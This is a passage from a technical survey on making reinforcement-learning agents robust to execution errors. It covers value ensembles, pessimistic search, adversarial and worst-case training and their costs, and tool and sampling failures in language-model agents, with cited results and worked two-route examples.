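A population varies the opponents' strategies but not the kind of error. Each member can only add to the action, by at most 0.25. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that such adversaries may be unable to imitate the altered robots. They also don't know why the population works, and suggest that one adversary with its own source of randomness might work as well.

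### Combining value estimates

An agent can also train several neural networks, each starting with different random weights, to estimate the same Q-function. Their estimates tend to differ more where there is less data, so the spread is a rough measure of the agent's uncertainty. The agent then needs an aggregation rule to combine the estimates into one score for each action.

The choice of rule can change the decision. Suppose the two-route agent has two estimates of each route's value, one based on a tremble rate of 0% and the other on 5%. The short route's estimates are 16 and 9.32, respectively, and the long route's are both 12.

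| Aggregation rule | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 16 | 12 | short |
| Mean | 12.66 | 12 | short |
| Mean minus 0.25 standard deviations | 11.83 | 12 | long |
| Minimum | 9.32 | 12 | long |

Majority voting is another option, but it ignores how much the routes differ in value under each member's assumptions. If three members assume error rates of 0%, 1% and 10%, two vote for the short route and one for the long. The averaging agent would take the long route, because the short route's mean value is lower, at 11.40.

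Rewarding disagreement between ensemble members is useful for exploration. *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles* (Miłoś, Kuciński and colleagues, 2019) combined tree search with several value functions and gave a bonus to actions on which those functions differed. This helped the agent find rare rewards in mazes and puzzles. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) uses an agent that simulates each plan in several learned models. When acting during training, the agent scores a plan by the highest return that any model predicts, but it updates its value function using the median, which limits the effect of a single over-optimistic model.

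The maximum is a poor rule for an agent that has finished exploring. A plan can be chosen because one member overestimates its value, even if every other member predicts a disaster. In the two-route example, a single member that assumes no trembles is enough to make the agent take the route along the drop.

### Pessimism during search

Search makes overestimates worse because it picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose ten actions are all worth 10, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 11.5 on average, although that action is no better than the rest.

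In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they added a short search to MR.Q, an algorithm that normally acts without one. The search chose the actions during data collection, but the value function was trained to evaluate a separate policy network. The value function therefore had to estimate the value of actions the agent had seldom tried, and it often overestimated them. The model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, an algorithm that benefits from the same search, so model inaccuracy was not the cause.

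To solve this, they trained ten value functions and used the lowest of the ten estimates in both learning and search. They also made a few smaller changes to the settings. The table gives average scores on four sets of simulated control tasks. Scores for the Gym robots are on a different scale from the other three sets.

| Tasks | No search | Search added | Search with minimum of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
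| Gym robots | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Humanoid with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The size of the ensemble and the rule for combining its value functions both contributed. Using two value functions instead of ten lowered the Gym score by 0.63, while using twenty made little difference. If the agent kept the minimum for learning but used the mean during search, the score fell by 0.33. Pessimism mattered much less on the DeepMind tasks, which have frequent rewards and don't end early when the robot falls.

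None of these tests included a perturbation, so the improvement came from protecting the agent against its own estimation errors. Chang and colleagues take the lowest of ten estimates of a single action's value, which guards against misjudging that value. Klima and colleagues also use a minimum, but they take it over the values of the available actions, which prepares the agent for executing the wrong one.

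### Noise that the agent never met in training

Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues (2026), in *HypEMBER*, tested an ensemble on errors that were absent from training. In use, their agent chooses the action that maximises

Q_mean(s, a) − λ × Q_std(s, a),

where Q_mean is the mean of the estimates, Q_std is their standard deviation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. During training the sign is reversed, so the agent seeks out uncertain actions. In the two-route example the standard deviation for the short route is 3.34, and the agent switches to the long route when λ exceeds about 0.2.

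Separate networks, called hypernetworks, generate the weights of the policies and value functions from the current state and the physical properties of the system. One task was to calm chaotic waves governed by an equation that also describes flame fronts, and the other was to steer a particle through a swirling flow. The agents trained without noise, then faced errors of up to 40% in their measurements, the physical properties, or both.

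Every agent got worse as the noise grew, usually with a sharp drop between 10% and 30%. HypEMBER and SUNRISE (an earlier ensemble method without hypernetworks) performed best under high noise. HypeRL, which has hypernetworks but no ensemble, did well with noise up to about 10%. The table shows total rewards in single episodes, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Task and condition | HypEMBER | SUNRISE | HypeRL |
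|---|---|---|---|
| Waves, no errors | −53.6 | −59.4 | −52.6 |
| Waves, both kinds of error | −76.7 | −84.7 | −89.1 |
| Flow, no errors | −9.8 | −8.8 | −44.7 |
| Flow, 40% measurement error | −315.9 | −629.8 | −376.6 |
| Flow, 40% error in properties | −9.1 | −8.3 | −155.2 |

When measurements in the flow were faulty, one ensemble method did worse than the method without an ensemble, and even HypEMBER's cost rose more than thirtyfold. These results come from individual runs, so they illustrate the trend but don't establish the size of the differences.

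The penalty for disagreement helped on the wave task when the measurements were noisy, but not when only the physical property was wrong. A likely reason is that a slightly wrong property value resembles many that the agent has seen, so the value functions can agree on a bad action. Noisy measurements may resemble nothing in the training data, so the value functions disagree about them. None of the tests disturbed the actions.

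### Learning when to be cautious

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, use an ensemble of reward models and a rule called k-of-N optimisation. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Draw N reward models at random from the ensemble.
2. Find the k models under which the current policy does worst, and average their rewards.
3. Shift the policy towards actions that do better under that average.

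If k equals N, the algorithm optimises the ordinary average. A 1-of-20 policy is much more cautious. For large N, the objective approaches the average of the worst fraction k/N, as in EPOpt. In the two-route example, which has two equally likely members, the 2-of-2 rule gives the short route its mean value of 12.66 and selects it. Under the 1-of-2 rule, the chance of drawing the 5% member at least once is three-quarters, so the short route is worth 0.75 × 9.32 + 0.25 × 16 = 10.99, and the rule selects the long route.

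In the first experiment, an agent looked at images of handwritten digits and received a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly. It could also ask for help, which always gave a reward of 0.25. After training, it saw pictures of clothing. An agent that relied on a single reward model asked for help with less than 2% of these pictures. The 1-of-20 policy asked 29% of the time when the algorithm optimised it for all the pictures together, and 89% when it optimised separately for each picture. The 1-of-20 policy rarely asked for help with familiar digits and still named at least 96.9% of them correctly.

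In a driving task that required planning, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training. When the researchers put them on the road, ordinary policies almost always kept driving at full speed. Cautious policies slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, although nobody had specified that slowing down was safe. Some reward models had generalised from the roadside crashes and predicted that a crash on the road would also bring a low reward.

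This algorithm wouldn't protect an agent from slips, though, because it assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action will do and is uncertain only about the rewards. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call that a strong assumption and explain that removing it makes robust policies much harder to compute.

### When all the members are wrong

The members of a value ensemble usually learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake. This happened in the experiments with digits. When the cautious policy was tested on letters instead of clothing, it often failed to ask for help with "o", "s" and "z", which look like 0, 5 and 2. When the reward models had been trained on only 1% of the training set, making the rule more pessimistic did not make the policy more cautious, because the models had not yet learned that asking for help reliably earned a small reward.

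Slips are a harder case than strange images. In the two-route example, suppose a hundred value functions learn from an agent that never slips. All of them will value the short route at 16 and the long one at 12. The standard deviation is zero, so the mean, the minimum and HypEMBER's rule all select the short route. The agent may have walked the path beside the drop thousands of times, so the path is familiar and only the slip is new. Unlike an obstacle on the road, a slip doesn't show up in the agent's observations beforehand.

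The two members in the earlier calculation disagreed only because the designer gave them different tremble rates. Those rates are a crude model of the perturbation. If the designer had supplied only rates of 0% and 1%, every member would have favoured the short route.

Disagreement can be useful after a slip, if the agent lands somewhere it has rarely been and has time to choose a careful way back. It could also help beforehand in combination with an error distribution. The trembling-hand score from earlier would become

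Σ over a′ of err(a′ | s, a) × [Q_mean(s, a′) − λ × Q_std(s, a′)].

The ensemble would then make the agent more cautious where an execution error could lead to an action whose consequences it can't predict well. But someone still has to supply err, the probability of each execution error.

### A set of policies to choose from

An agent that can't foresee a perturbation can learn several ways to do its task and try them when conditions change. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train such a set of behaviours in one unperturbed environment. Each episode begins with a random label, such as a number from 1 to 5, that selects the policy network's behaviour. A second network predicts the label from the states the agent visits. The agent receives a bonus for making the label easy to predict, but only if its ordinary return is within a margin ε of the best known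 return. The labels therefore come to represent different solutions, none much worse than the best.

Under new conditions, the agent runs each policy for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return. According to Kumar and colleagues, this should work in altered environments whose best policy follows the same paths in the original environment and loses no more than ε in return there. One example is an environment where a path is blocked but a slightly longer way round exists.

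The experiments used five policies per method on three simulated robots, with an obstacle, a sudden force on a joint, or motors that temporarily stopped working. The diverse policies were at least as robust as either one ordinary maximum-entropy policy or five policies trained without the diversity bonus. All methods failed on most tasks when the disturbance was large. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

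The robot's best policy often changed with the disturbance. With no force on HalfCheetah's joint, the fifth policy had the highest return, −72. At a force of 300, its return of −424 was the second worst, and the first policy's −223 was the best. At 500, the third policy was best. An agent that kept only its best policy from training would not have had the others to use when the force changed.

In the two-route example, the long route's return is 4 lower than the short one's, so it can be in the set only if ε is at least 4. Trying each policy once would then work well for discovering a fallen tree on the short route, but poorly for discovering trembles. At a tremble rate of 10%, the agent gets past the drop on its first attempt 66% of the time. It then sees a return of 16, compares it with 12, and keeps the short route, whose expected return is actually 3.62. Eight trials of each route would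 reduce the chance of this mistake to about 3%, but the agent would fall nearly three times on average.

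## What does worst-case training cost, and when does it fail?

Worst-case training lets an agent prepare for execution errors without first having to fail because of them, but the agent earns less return than it could whenever the real errors are milder than the ones it prepared for. Training against an adversary may also never converge on a policy, and a policy that withstands one kind of error may fail under another.

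### The price of caution

Suppose the tremble rate in the two-route example is either 0% or 10%, and nobody knows which. Each route's regret is how far it falls short of the better route at the true rate.

| Route | Return at 0% | Return at 10% | Regret at 0% | Regret at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 16 | 3.62 | 0 | 8.38 |
| Long | 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

The long route has the higher worst-case return and the lower maximum regret. The agent can reduce its maximum expected regret further by choosing at random. If it takes the short route with probability p, its expected regret is 4(1 − p) at a rate of 0% and 8.38p at a rate of 10%. Both equal 2.71 when p is about 32%, and any other p raises one of them. A random choice never improves the worst-case return here, because any chance of taking the short route lowers the return at 10%.

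The cap of 2.71 holds only on average over the random choice. An agent that chooses once and picks the wrong route still has a regret of 4 or 8.38. The owner of 100 such robots could send 32 by the short route and 68 by the long one, which would keep the average regret per robot to at most about 2.7.

The same mixture is best if the rate can be anything from 0% to 10%, because each route's regret is largest at one end of the range. If the range extends to 20%, the short route's regret can reach 17.25, the best p falls to 19%, and the cap rises to 3.25. The answer still depends on the range the designer chooses. Most robust planning methods maximise the worst-case return instead of minimising regret, according to *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*.

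Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, let the designer see the whole exchange between nominal and worst-case performance before choosing a policy. A policy is Pareto efficient, or non-dominated, if no other policy does better on one of these measures without doing worse on the other. Every such policy maximises

λ × (nominal return) + (1 − λ) × (worst-case return)

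for some weight λ between 0 and 1. In the two-route example, with tremble rates of up to 10%, the short route has the higher score if λ is above 0.68. An agent that mixes the routes pays 2.1 points of worst-case return for every point of nominal return it gains.

If only the rewards are uncertain, and independently so in each state, a single pass can find a best policy for every λ. The algorithm solves a linear program for λ = 0, then raises λ and moves to a neighbouring solution whenever that one becomes better. Xu and Mannor tried this on a machine whose running costs rise and become less certain as it wears. At each stage, the operator either replaces the machine at a known price or keeps it running. The lowest nominal cost was 16.79, from a policy with a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most cautious policy cut the worst-case cost by 12%, to 25.68, but raised the nominal cost by 12%, to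 18.76. The operator could choose any compromise between these two policies.

A small counterexample shows that uncertain transitions are harder. An agent starts on branch A or B with equal probability. Branch B always leads to a junction. Branch A leads to a reward of 10 in the nominal model and to the same junction in the worst case. At the junction, a safe action gives a reward of 5, while a risky one gives 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case.

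With λ = 0.5, an agent that arrives from branch B should take the risky action, which scores 6, while the safe action scores 5. An agent that arrives from branch A should take the safe action. It would never have reached the junction in the nominal model, so its choice there affects only the worst case, where the safe action scores 5 and the risky one scores 4. The best action depends on how the agent reached the junction, so a planner that looks only at the current state can't find it. Trembles can cause the same problem because they change the transition probabilities.

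Partial knowledge of how likely the errors are can also reduce the return lost to caution. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, maximise the expected return under the least favourable probability distribution that fits what the designer knows. They showed that this problem reduces to an ordinary robust decision process, which can be solved in polynomial time under mild conditions. Suppose there is at least a 90% chance that the two-route agent never trembles, and its tremble rate is otherwise at most 10%. The short route is then worth at least 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 3.62 = 14.76, so the agent should take it.

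### Adjusting the adversary's strength

In adversarial training, the adversary's strength determines how much nominal return (return in the unchanged training environment) the agent gives up. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) measures this with the noisy version of Tessler and colleagues' method, in which the adversary contributes a share α of every action. With α = 0.2, nominal return fell sharply on the simulated robots Hopper and HalfCheetah. With α = 0.01, it stayed close to that of ordinary training. But on most tasks, the policies trained with α = 0.2 kept a larger share of their return when the robots' masses changed. Between these values, nominal return generally fell as α rose, though not smoothly, so finding a good α takes several training runs for each robot.

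Their own method changes α during training. It measures the distance d between the agent's action and the adversary's, compares it with a running average d̄, and updates

α ← α + c × sign(d̄ − d) × σ(|d̄ − d|),

where c is a step size and σ is an increasing function. The executed action differs from the intended one by α × d, so raising α when d is small keeps the total disturbance from changing too much. (Elsewhere in the paper, the explanation is that the attack should weaken when the two actions are close. The published formula strengthens it.)

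Liu, Kuang and Wang trained four simulated robots with α starting at 0.1 and tested each in 121 combinations of mass and friction. On most robots, the adaptive method's training return was nearly as high as that of soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm it builds on. In the altered environments, it did better overall than both SAC and training with a fixed α.

It is less clear that the adaptation itself is responsible. A further test on Hopper varied β, the weight of past values in the running average. With β = 0.5, the average return was 3,043 without an attack and 2,621 when an adversary falsified the observations. With β = 1, the running average stays at its starting value of zero, so if the code follows the published formula, α can only fall and the adversary's influence fades away. The returns were still 2,972 and 2,566, and the differences are much smaller than the spread of the results.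 A later benchmark also suggests that the adaptation may not be responsible. In *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), simulated robot hands played the piano with random errors in their actions, and the adaptive method and plain SAC both held up better than the other algorithms tested.

The method also has no information about how strong the real errors will be, because it adjusts α only to the course of training.

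### Why the two players may never settle

An agent and its adversary can chase each other in circles. Take the robot that leans into the wind. Let x be its lean and y the wind's push, both positive towards the north, and let the adversary's gain be x × y. The robot does badly if it leans the way the wind is pushing, so it lowers x when y is positive. The adversary raises y when x is positive. Neither can gain by moving if x and y are both zero, but small steps by each player don't lead there:

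- If both players update at the same moment with a step size of 0.1, they spiral outwards. After 100 steps, they are 64% farther from the solution than at the start.
- If they take turns, they circle the solution about once every 63 steps without settling on it.

Averaging x and y over time would give nearly the right answer here, but this remedy is hard to apply to robots because averaging the weights of two neural networks doesn't generally produce a mixture of their policies. Tessler and colleagues avoid the problem in their convergence proof by assuming that the agent solves its whole task exactly before each change to the adversary, which networks that learn in small gradient steps don't do.

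Another cause of instability is that an adversary can usually do more harm simply by pushing harder. In *Taming the Adversary*, the robot tries to keep the cost of its task low, and the adversary maximises a fraction:

(total cost) / (total squared disturbance).

Suppose a force of 1 leads to a cost of 2, for a ratio of 2. Doubling the force quadruples the denominator. If the cost rises to 6, the ratio falls to 1.5, so the adversary does better with the smaller force. An ordinary adversary would still choose the larger one. If the larger force topples the pole and the cost rises to 12 instead, the ratio rises to 3, and the adversary does better with the larger force.

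As written, this fraction would let an adversary make the ratio arbitrarily large by barely pushing, because the robot always incurs some cost. The algorithm avoids this by adding 1 to each estimate it divides by. The paper does not prove that training converges, and it gives no worst-case guarantee.

The results, averaged over 20 training runs, were nevertheless good on a robot cart that balances a double pendulum. Without any disturbance, the cost was 0.08, about a thirtieth of the cost for DDPG, the algorithm the method builds on. With a constant sideways force of 4, the robot fell in 8% of episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for the other methods. At a force of 6, above the adversary's limit of 5 during training, it fell in 78% of episodes, only slightly less often than with the other methods.

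Another difficulty is that an untrained policy learns little from a strong adversary, which a curriculum can address. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander in three stages. It first learned to land without disturbances, then with random disturbances of increasing strength, and only then against an adversary. In the last stage, the adversary and the lander trained in turns. Performance fell as the adversary found a weakness and recovered as the lander learned to counter it. The early stages ensured that the lander could land before it met the adversary, but a curriculum does not prevent the two players from cycling through strategies and counter-strategies afterwards.

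### Errors that training left out

The experiments in *Taming the Adversary* also show that the protection can be narrow. The table gives average costs (lower is better) for a cart with a single pendulum. The last column shows the worst result over 15 combinations of pole and cart mass.

| Training | No disturbance | Constant force of 6 | Worst change in mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (DDPG) | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
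| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Pinto and colleagues | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Tessler and colleagues, probabilistic | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Tessler and colleagues, noisy | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Ratio objective | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Training with random masses gave the best result when masses changed and the worst under a constant force. Training with random forces did badly on both tests, including the one with a constant force. Unlike a constant force, random forces change at every step and largely cancel. If each of 100 pushes is equally likely to go left or right, they typically add up to about 10 pushes in one direction, while an adversary that always pushes left produces the full 100.

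The lunar lander had the same weakness. After training with random disturbances (an outside force, misaligned thrust and a loss of fuel efficiency), it coped well with most random tests, but an adversary could still spoil its landings without exceeding the limits used in training. Adversarial training made the lander more robust to strong disturbances but less precise under some mild ones. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest mixing undisturbed, random and adversarial episodes throughout training, or training against many opponents, as in adversarial populations.

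Their adversary could change each disturbance only by a limited amount per step. If a side force ranges from −1 to 1 but can change by only 0.1 per step, going from one extreme to the other takes 20 steps, so the lander need not prepare for gusts that reverse instantly. This limit shrinks the uncertainty set, so the policy loses less performance by being cautious. But the worst disturbance at each step now depends on the previous one, so the set is no longer rectangular, and the best policy may need to know the current disturbance. The simulated lander observed it directly, but a real one would have to estimate it. As Kujur (2026) notes in *When Actions Disappear*, a 2024 method called GRAD also trains agents against disturbances that are linked over time.

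Transfer between actions, observations and the environment is weaker still. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments on teams of agents that controlled robot hands, drones, traffic lights or power grids. The teams trained without perturbations and then faced 13 kinds of error: six in observations, six in actions and one in the environment. The action errors mixed an agent's policy with a random or hostile one, which had a weight of 10% when every agent was affected and 20% when only one was.

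A policy's robustness to one kind of action error was a much better predictor of its robustness to other action errors than to observation errors. Robustness to errors in a single agent also poorly predicted robustness to errors in the whole team. Li and colleagues call these categories "uncorrelated", but their statistical test shows only that correlations are lower between categories than within them.

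Robustness also depended on the learning algorithm. MADDPG, which adds noise to its actions throughout training, did best under action errors, while two algorithms whose policies become more deterministic as they learn did better under observation errors. Policies that performed better without errors also tended to be more robust to mild errors, but this correlation weakened as the errors did more damage. A designer who expects only rare, harmless errors may therefore not need robust training.

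None of these teams had trained to withstand errors, so the study shows which strengths tend to occur together, but not directly whether training against one error protects against another. On that question, Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams trained to withstand action errors were still vulnerable to observation errors. Li and colleagues also raised average robustness by 35% and nominal performance by 53% just by choosing better training settings for each task. But they chose the settings partly based on results under perturbation, so the robustness gain isn't evidence of protection against unforeseen errors.

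Xu and colleagues tested six kinds of disturbance in a single task, playing *Clair de Lune* with two hands. They disturbed the actions, the observations, the reward, gravity, the friction between fingers and keys, or the starting position of the hands. Errors in the actions and the starting position harmed PPO most, while changes in gravity and friction mattered less. This ranking depends on the size chosen for each disturbance, and there is no natural way to match a change in gravity to a slip of a finger. Still, the result makes sense for a task in which a finger must hit a narrow key at the right moment.

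An action can also disappear, as when a motor breaks or a software service shuts down. Kujur trained one adversary to remove an action from a card player's options and another to replace the action the player chose. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and two actions, the player's average result was −0.02 without an attack, −0.24 when the adversary replaced actions and −1.01 when it removed them.

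Kujur attributes the gap to replacement leaving the player free to choose. That can't be the whole reason, because an adversary that may replace any action can imitate a removal by stepping in whenever the player picks the forbidden action. The replacing adversary must therefore have intervened less often than it could have, or failed to learn its best attack in the time allowed.

The guarantee for Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic version still does not cover removal, because a removed action has no chance of taking effect. In Leduc poker, a larger game, removing actions at random during training improved the player's result from −2.45 to −1.82, but training with a set of fixed random removals did not help (−2.64). Even a player trained from scratch with the adversary's final choice of removals scored only −2.71. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because training cannot restore the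 best action once it has been removed.

In a grid game where a player had to reach a goal without being caught, permanently removing the action "up" did no harm because the player took other routes. Removing the most important action in each position lowered the average result from 0.70 to −0.58. Kujur therefore recommends keeping alternatives where losing an action would do the most harm. The planner RESPLAN does this by searching for routes that still work after k actions fail.

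### Do adversaries help robots or harm them?

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, found that adversarial training made a real robot worse at its task, which was to follow a person at a distance of about a metre. One network recognised the hand gestures that switched the robot on and off, and another turned laser scans into motor commands. Adversarial training replaced the networks' inputs with the most misleading ones within set limits. The resulting networks provably withstood such inputs, but in the real world they performed significantly worse than networks with standard training. The strictness of the robustness requirement affected performance most.

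According to a theorem in the paper, if training keeps the worst error inside certain protected regions below the average training error, the expected error outside those regions is at least as large as the error inside. On a robot, concentrating error outside the protected regions can be worse than having a small error everywhere, because one bad turn may cause a crash. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, repeated the assessment with newer training methods on driving, navigation and gesture recognition. They found progress but concluded that the methods still needed to improve to help in practice.

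Pinto et al. and Tessler et al., however, found that an adversary often raised nominal performance, and the double pendulum is an even stronger example of this. The difference may come partly from what the adversary can change. Lechner et al. disturbed the inputs of networks that learned from a fixed set of examples, so the adversary only made the task harder. In reinforcement learning, an adversary that disturbs actions also changes which states the agent visits, which can help the agent explore.

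The quality of ordinary training matters too. On the double pendulum, DDPG did badly even without disturbances. Random pushes alone lowered the cost to 0.91, and the ratio objective lowered it to 0.08. On the single pendulum, DDPG already did well, and Tessler and colleagues' two methods raised its undisturbed cost about sevenfold and thirteenfold. The ratio objective roughly tripled it, although results varied so much between runs that this may be chance. When Nie and colleagues used the stronger algorithm TD3 as their baseline, the older adversarial methods also had lower nominal returns. An adversary that improves nominal performance may therefore be compensating for a weak training algorithm, in which case a better algorithm could achieve the same without one.

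### Estimating the errors from data

If the price of caution depends on the size of the uncertainty set, it makes sense to measure that size instead of guessing it. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, do this for robots that see through cameras:

1. Train a world model on recorded images and actions. It predicts a probability distribution for what happens next.
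2. Define the uncertainty set as all distributions within a certain distance of this prediction, leaving out those that too often lead to situations unlike any in the recordings.
3. Find the largest gap between prediction and reality in each of a separate group of recordings, and choose the distance that covers, for example, 99% of them.
4. Train an adversary to pick the worst prediction in the set, and a safety policy to withstand it.

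If new runs resemble the recordings from step 3, this distance will cover at least 99% of them too. In a test on a simulated car whose steering command was randomly reversed, which is an action error, the safety policy took over whenever it rated the next action too dangerous. The new method failed in 3.8% of runs, compared with 11.4% for an ordinary safety policy based on the same world model.

They also halved and doubled the calibrated distance. The table shows how often the system mistook safe states for dangerous ones, and vice versa, when steering was reversed and when disturbances pushed the car off course.

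| Distance | Steering: false alarms | Steering: missed dangers | Pushes: false alarms | Pushes: missed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.1% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Calibrated | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Double | 12.6% | 2.2% | 73.3% | 0.7% |

Doubling the distance made the system classify almost three-quarters of the safe states as dangerous when pushes disturbed the car. The effect was even stronger in a simulated task where an arm had to slide one block onto another. Without the check for unfamiliar situations, the adversary could exploit impossible predictions, and the arm became so cautious that it never completed the task. The task policy succeeded in 44% of runs without a safety system and in 73% with the new method. On a real arm that served a fried egg from a spatula, the method reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

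This is still a model of the perturbation, but the system learns it from data. The recordings of the car included random steering reversals. If they had not, there would have been no basis for including reversals in the calibrated set, and the guarantee would not have covered them.

Simpler agents can also use data in this way, especially if they keep several non-dominated policies and postpone choosing between them. In the two-route example, the agent can start on the long route, where slips carry no penalty, and count how often it trembles. After 102 steps without a slip, it can rule out a tremble rate above 2.9% with 95% confidence and switch to the short route. An agent with a true rate of 1% would probably slip at least once in those steps and need more to be sure. Counting slips on safe ground loses far less reward than trying the short route eight times, but it works only if the agent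 trembles no more often beside the drop than elsewhere.

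## Do language-model agents withstand execution errors?

A language-model agent acts by writing text. It might type a command such as "open cabinet 1", click a button in a web shop, or call a tool, such as a program that looks up a price. The language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the agent usually draws its text from these probabilities one token at a time.

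These actions can go wrong when the agent happens to sample a command it would rarely choose. A tool can also fail when the command is right, for example because a server times out. The operator may also have compressed the model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the probabilities behind every action. Of these faults, the unlikely sample is closest to a tremble. Compression is more like a worn motor, because the fault is present at every step.

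Luck alone can make a large difference. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, had six models repeat the same 24 tasks, most of which take only a handful of tool calls. Two runs without any faults ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. (A different end state isn't always a failure.)

### How errors add up

If each of an agent's steps has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of no error in 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. If the agent can repair nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of avoiding such damage in 50 steps is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95%. The agent could then work for 500 steps before this chance fell to 61%. This calculation ignores the extra steps that repairs take.

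*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes a similar argument to Yann LeCun: with a 1% error rate per token, a text of 100 tokens is correct only 37% of the time. The paper objects that a few key tokens carry most of the risk. *LEAD* (2026) reports the same pattern in long puzzles. Even when the prompt contained the solution strategy, models made errors carrying it out, mostly on a few hard steps.

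Concentrating errors in a few steps hardly changes the chance of completing a task without one. If each of the 50 steps goes wrong 1% of the time, that chance is 61%. If five steps each go wrong 10% of the time and the rest never do, it is 59%. But the agent gains much more from checking the right steps when errors are concentrated. Halving the error rate on the five risky steps raises the chance from 59% to 77%, while halving it on any five steps of the task with even errors raises it only from 61% to 62%.

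One mistake can make a language model more likely to make another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that the more mistakes were planted in the record of a model's earlier steps, the less accurate the model was on later steps. Larger models did better with long records that had no mistakes, but size didn't eliminate the effect of planted ones.

### Bad plans and unlucky draws

Jeong, Kim and Lee (2026), in *TAPE*, separate planning errors from sampling errors. In a planning error, the agent intends an action that puts the goal out of reach. In a sampling error, it writes a different action from the one it intended. Let ε_p and ε_s be the probabilities of these errors at each step. Let δ_b be the chance that a sampling error ruins a good intention, and δ_r the chance that it rescues a bad one. If an agent decides one step at a time and the task takes at least T steps, its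 chance of success is at most

[(1 − ε_p)(1 − ε_s × δ_b) + ε_p × ε_s × δ_r]ᵀ.

With perfect planning, a sampling error rate of 1% and a δ_b of 10%, this limit over 50 steps is 95%, as in the example with repairs. A planning error rate of 1% lowers it to about 58%.

TAPE addresses both kinds of error:

1. The model writes several plans, and TAPE merges them into a graph of states and actions.
2. A separate solver finds the best path through the graph.
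3. At each step, the program forces the model to write exactly the planned action, a technique called constrained decoding.
4. If the action leads to an unexpected state, the process starts again from step 1.

Jeong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 mini on Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push of a box can make the goal unreachable. ReAct chooses one action at a time, while Plan-and-Act first writes a plan to guide its actions.

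| Method | Planning errors | Sampling errors | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.7% | 8.3% | 5% |
| Plan-and-Act | 47.7% | 4.7% | 17% |
| TAPE | 36.7% | 0% | 46% |

Constrained decoding eliminated sampling errors, whereas no controller can eliminate the errors caused by a slipping motor. When the model could write freely, the otherwise unchanged method solved only 36% of the puzzles. Yet planning errors were six times as common as sampling errors under ReAct, and they remained frequent under TAPE. Constrained decoding can't correct them, because it makes the model follow the plan even when the plan is bad. It also doesn't help when a correct command fails outside the model.

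### When a tool fails

Tool failures are common. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) describes a log of 177,700 tool results from nine public benchmarks, of which 24,510 (13.8%) were errors. At that rate, an agent making ten calls would encounter at least one error 77% of the time if errors were independent. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), randomly rejecting 10% of tool calls noticeably lowered performance on tasks of every length.

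Ordinary planning can account for failures if their rate is known. In *ResiliBench*, Ao, Min and colleagues (2026) did this for 5,040 tasks with 30 simulated tools, whose basic success rate was 80%. They treated the choice of tools as a Markov decision process, calculated the sequence with the highest expected success, and put it in the prompt. Seven models then succeeded on 62.1% of tasks on average, compared with 51.4% when the prompt gave only the task and 50.8% when they were asked to reason step by step. The prompt with the calculated sequence also told the models which tools to use and in what order, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from allowing for failures.

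Following instructions can also hurt an agent's performance when the instructions contain mistakes. When Ao and colleagues put deliberate mistakes into the workflow, the success rate of GPT-4o mini fell only from 67.7% to 62.2%, but that of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.1% to 20.0%.

After a failure, an agent must decide whether to try again, switch to another tool or give up. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which they controlled which choice was right. Each call to a working tool had a 40% chance of failing, with at most five failures per task. In 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, the failures lowered the success rate, by as much as 46.7 percentage points.

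Two remedies were compared on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on customer service tasks for a shop. One trains the model by reinforcement learning with unreliable tools. The other, Bayesian Tool Memory, adds information to the prompt about which tools can replace each other, when to retry or stop, and how often agents have recovered from each kind of error.

| Agent | Success without failures | Success with failures |
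|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Trained | 64.5% | 26.4% |
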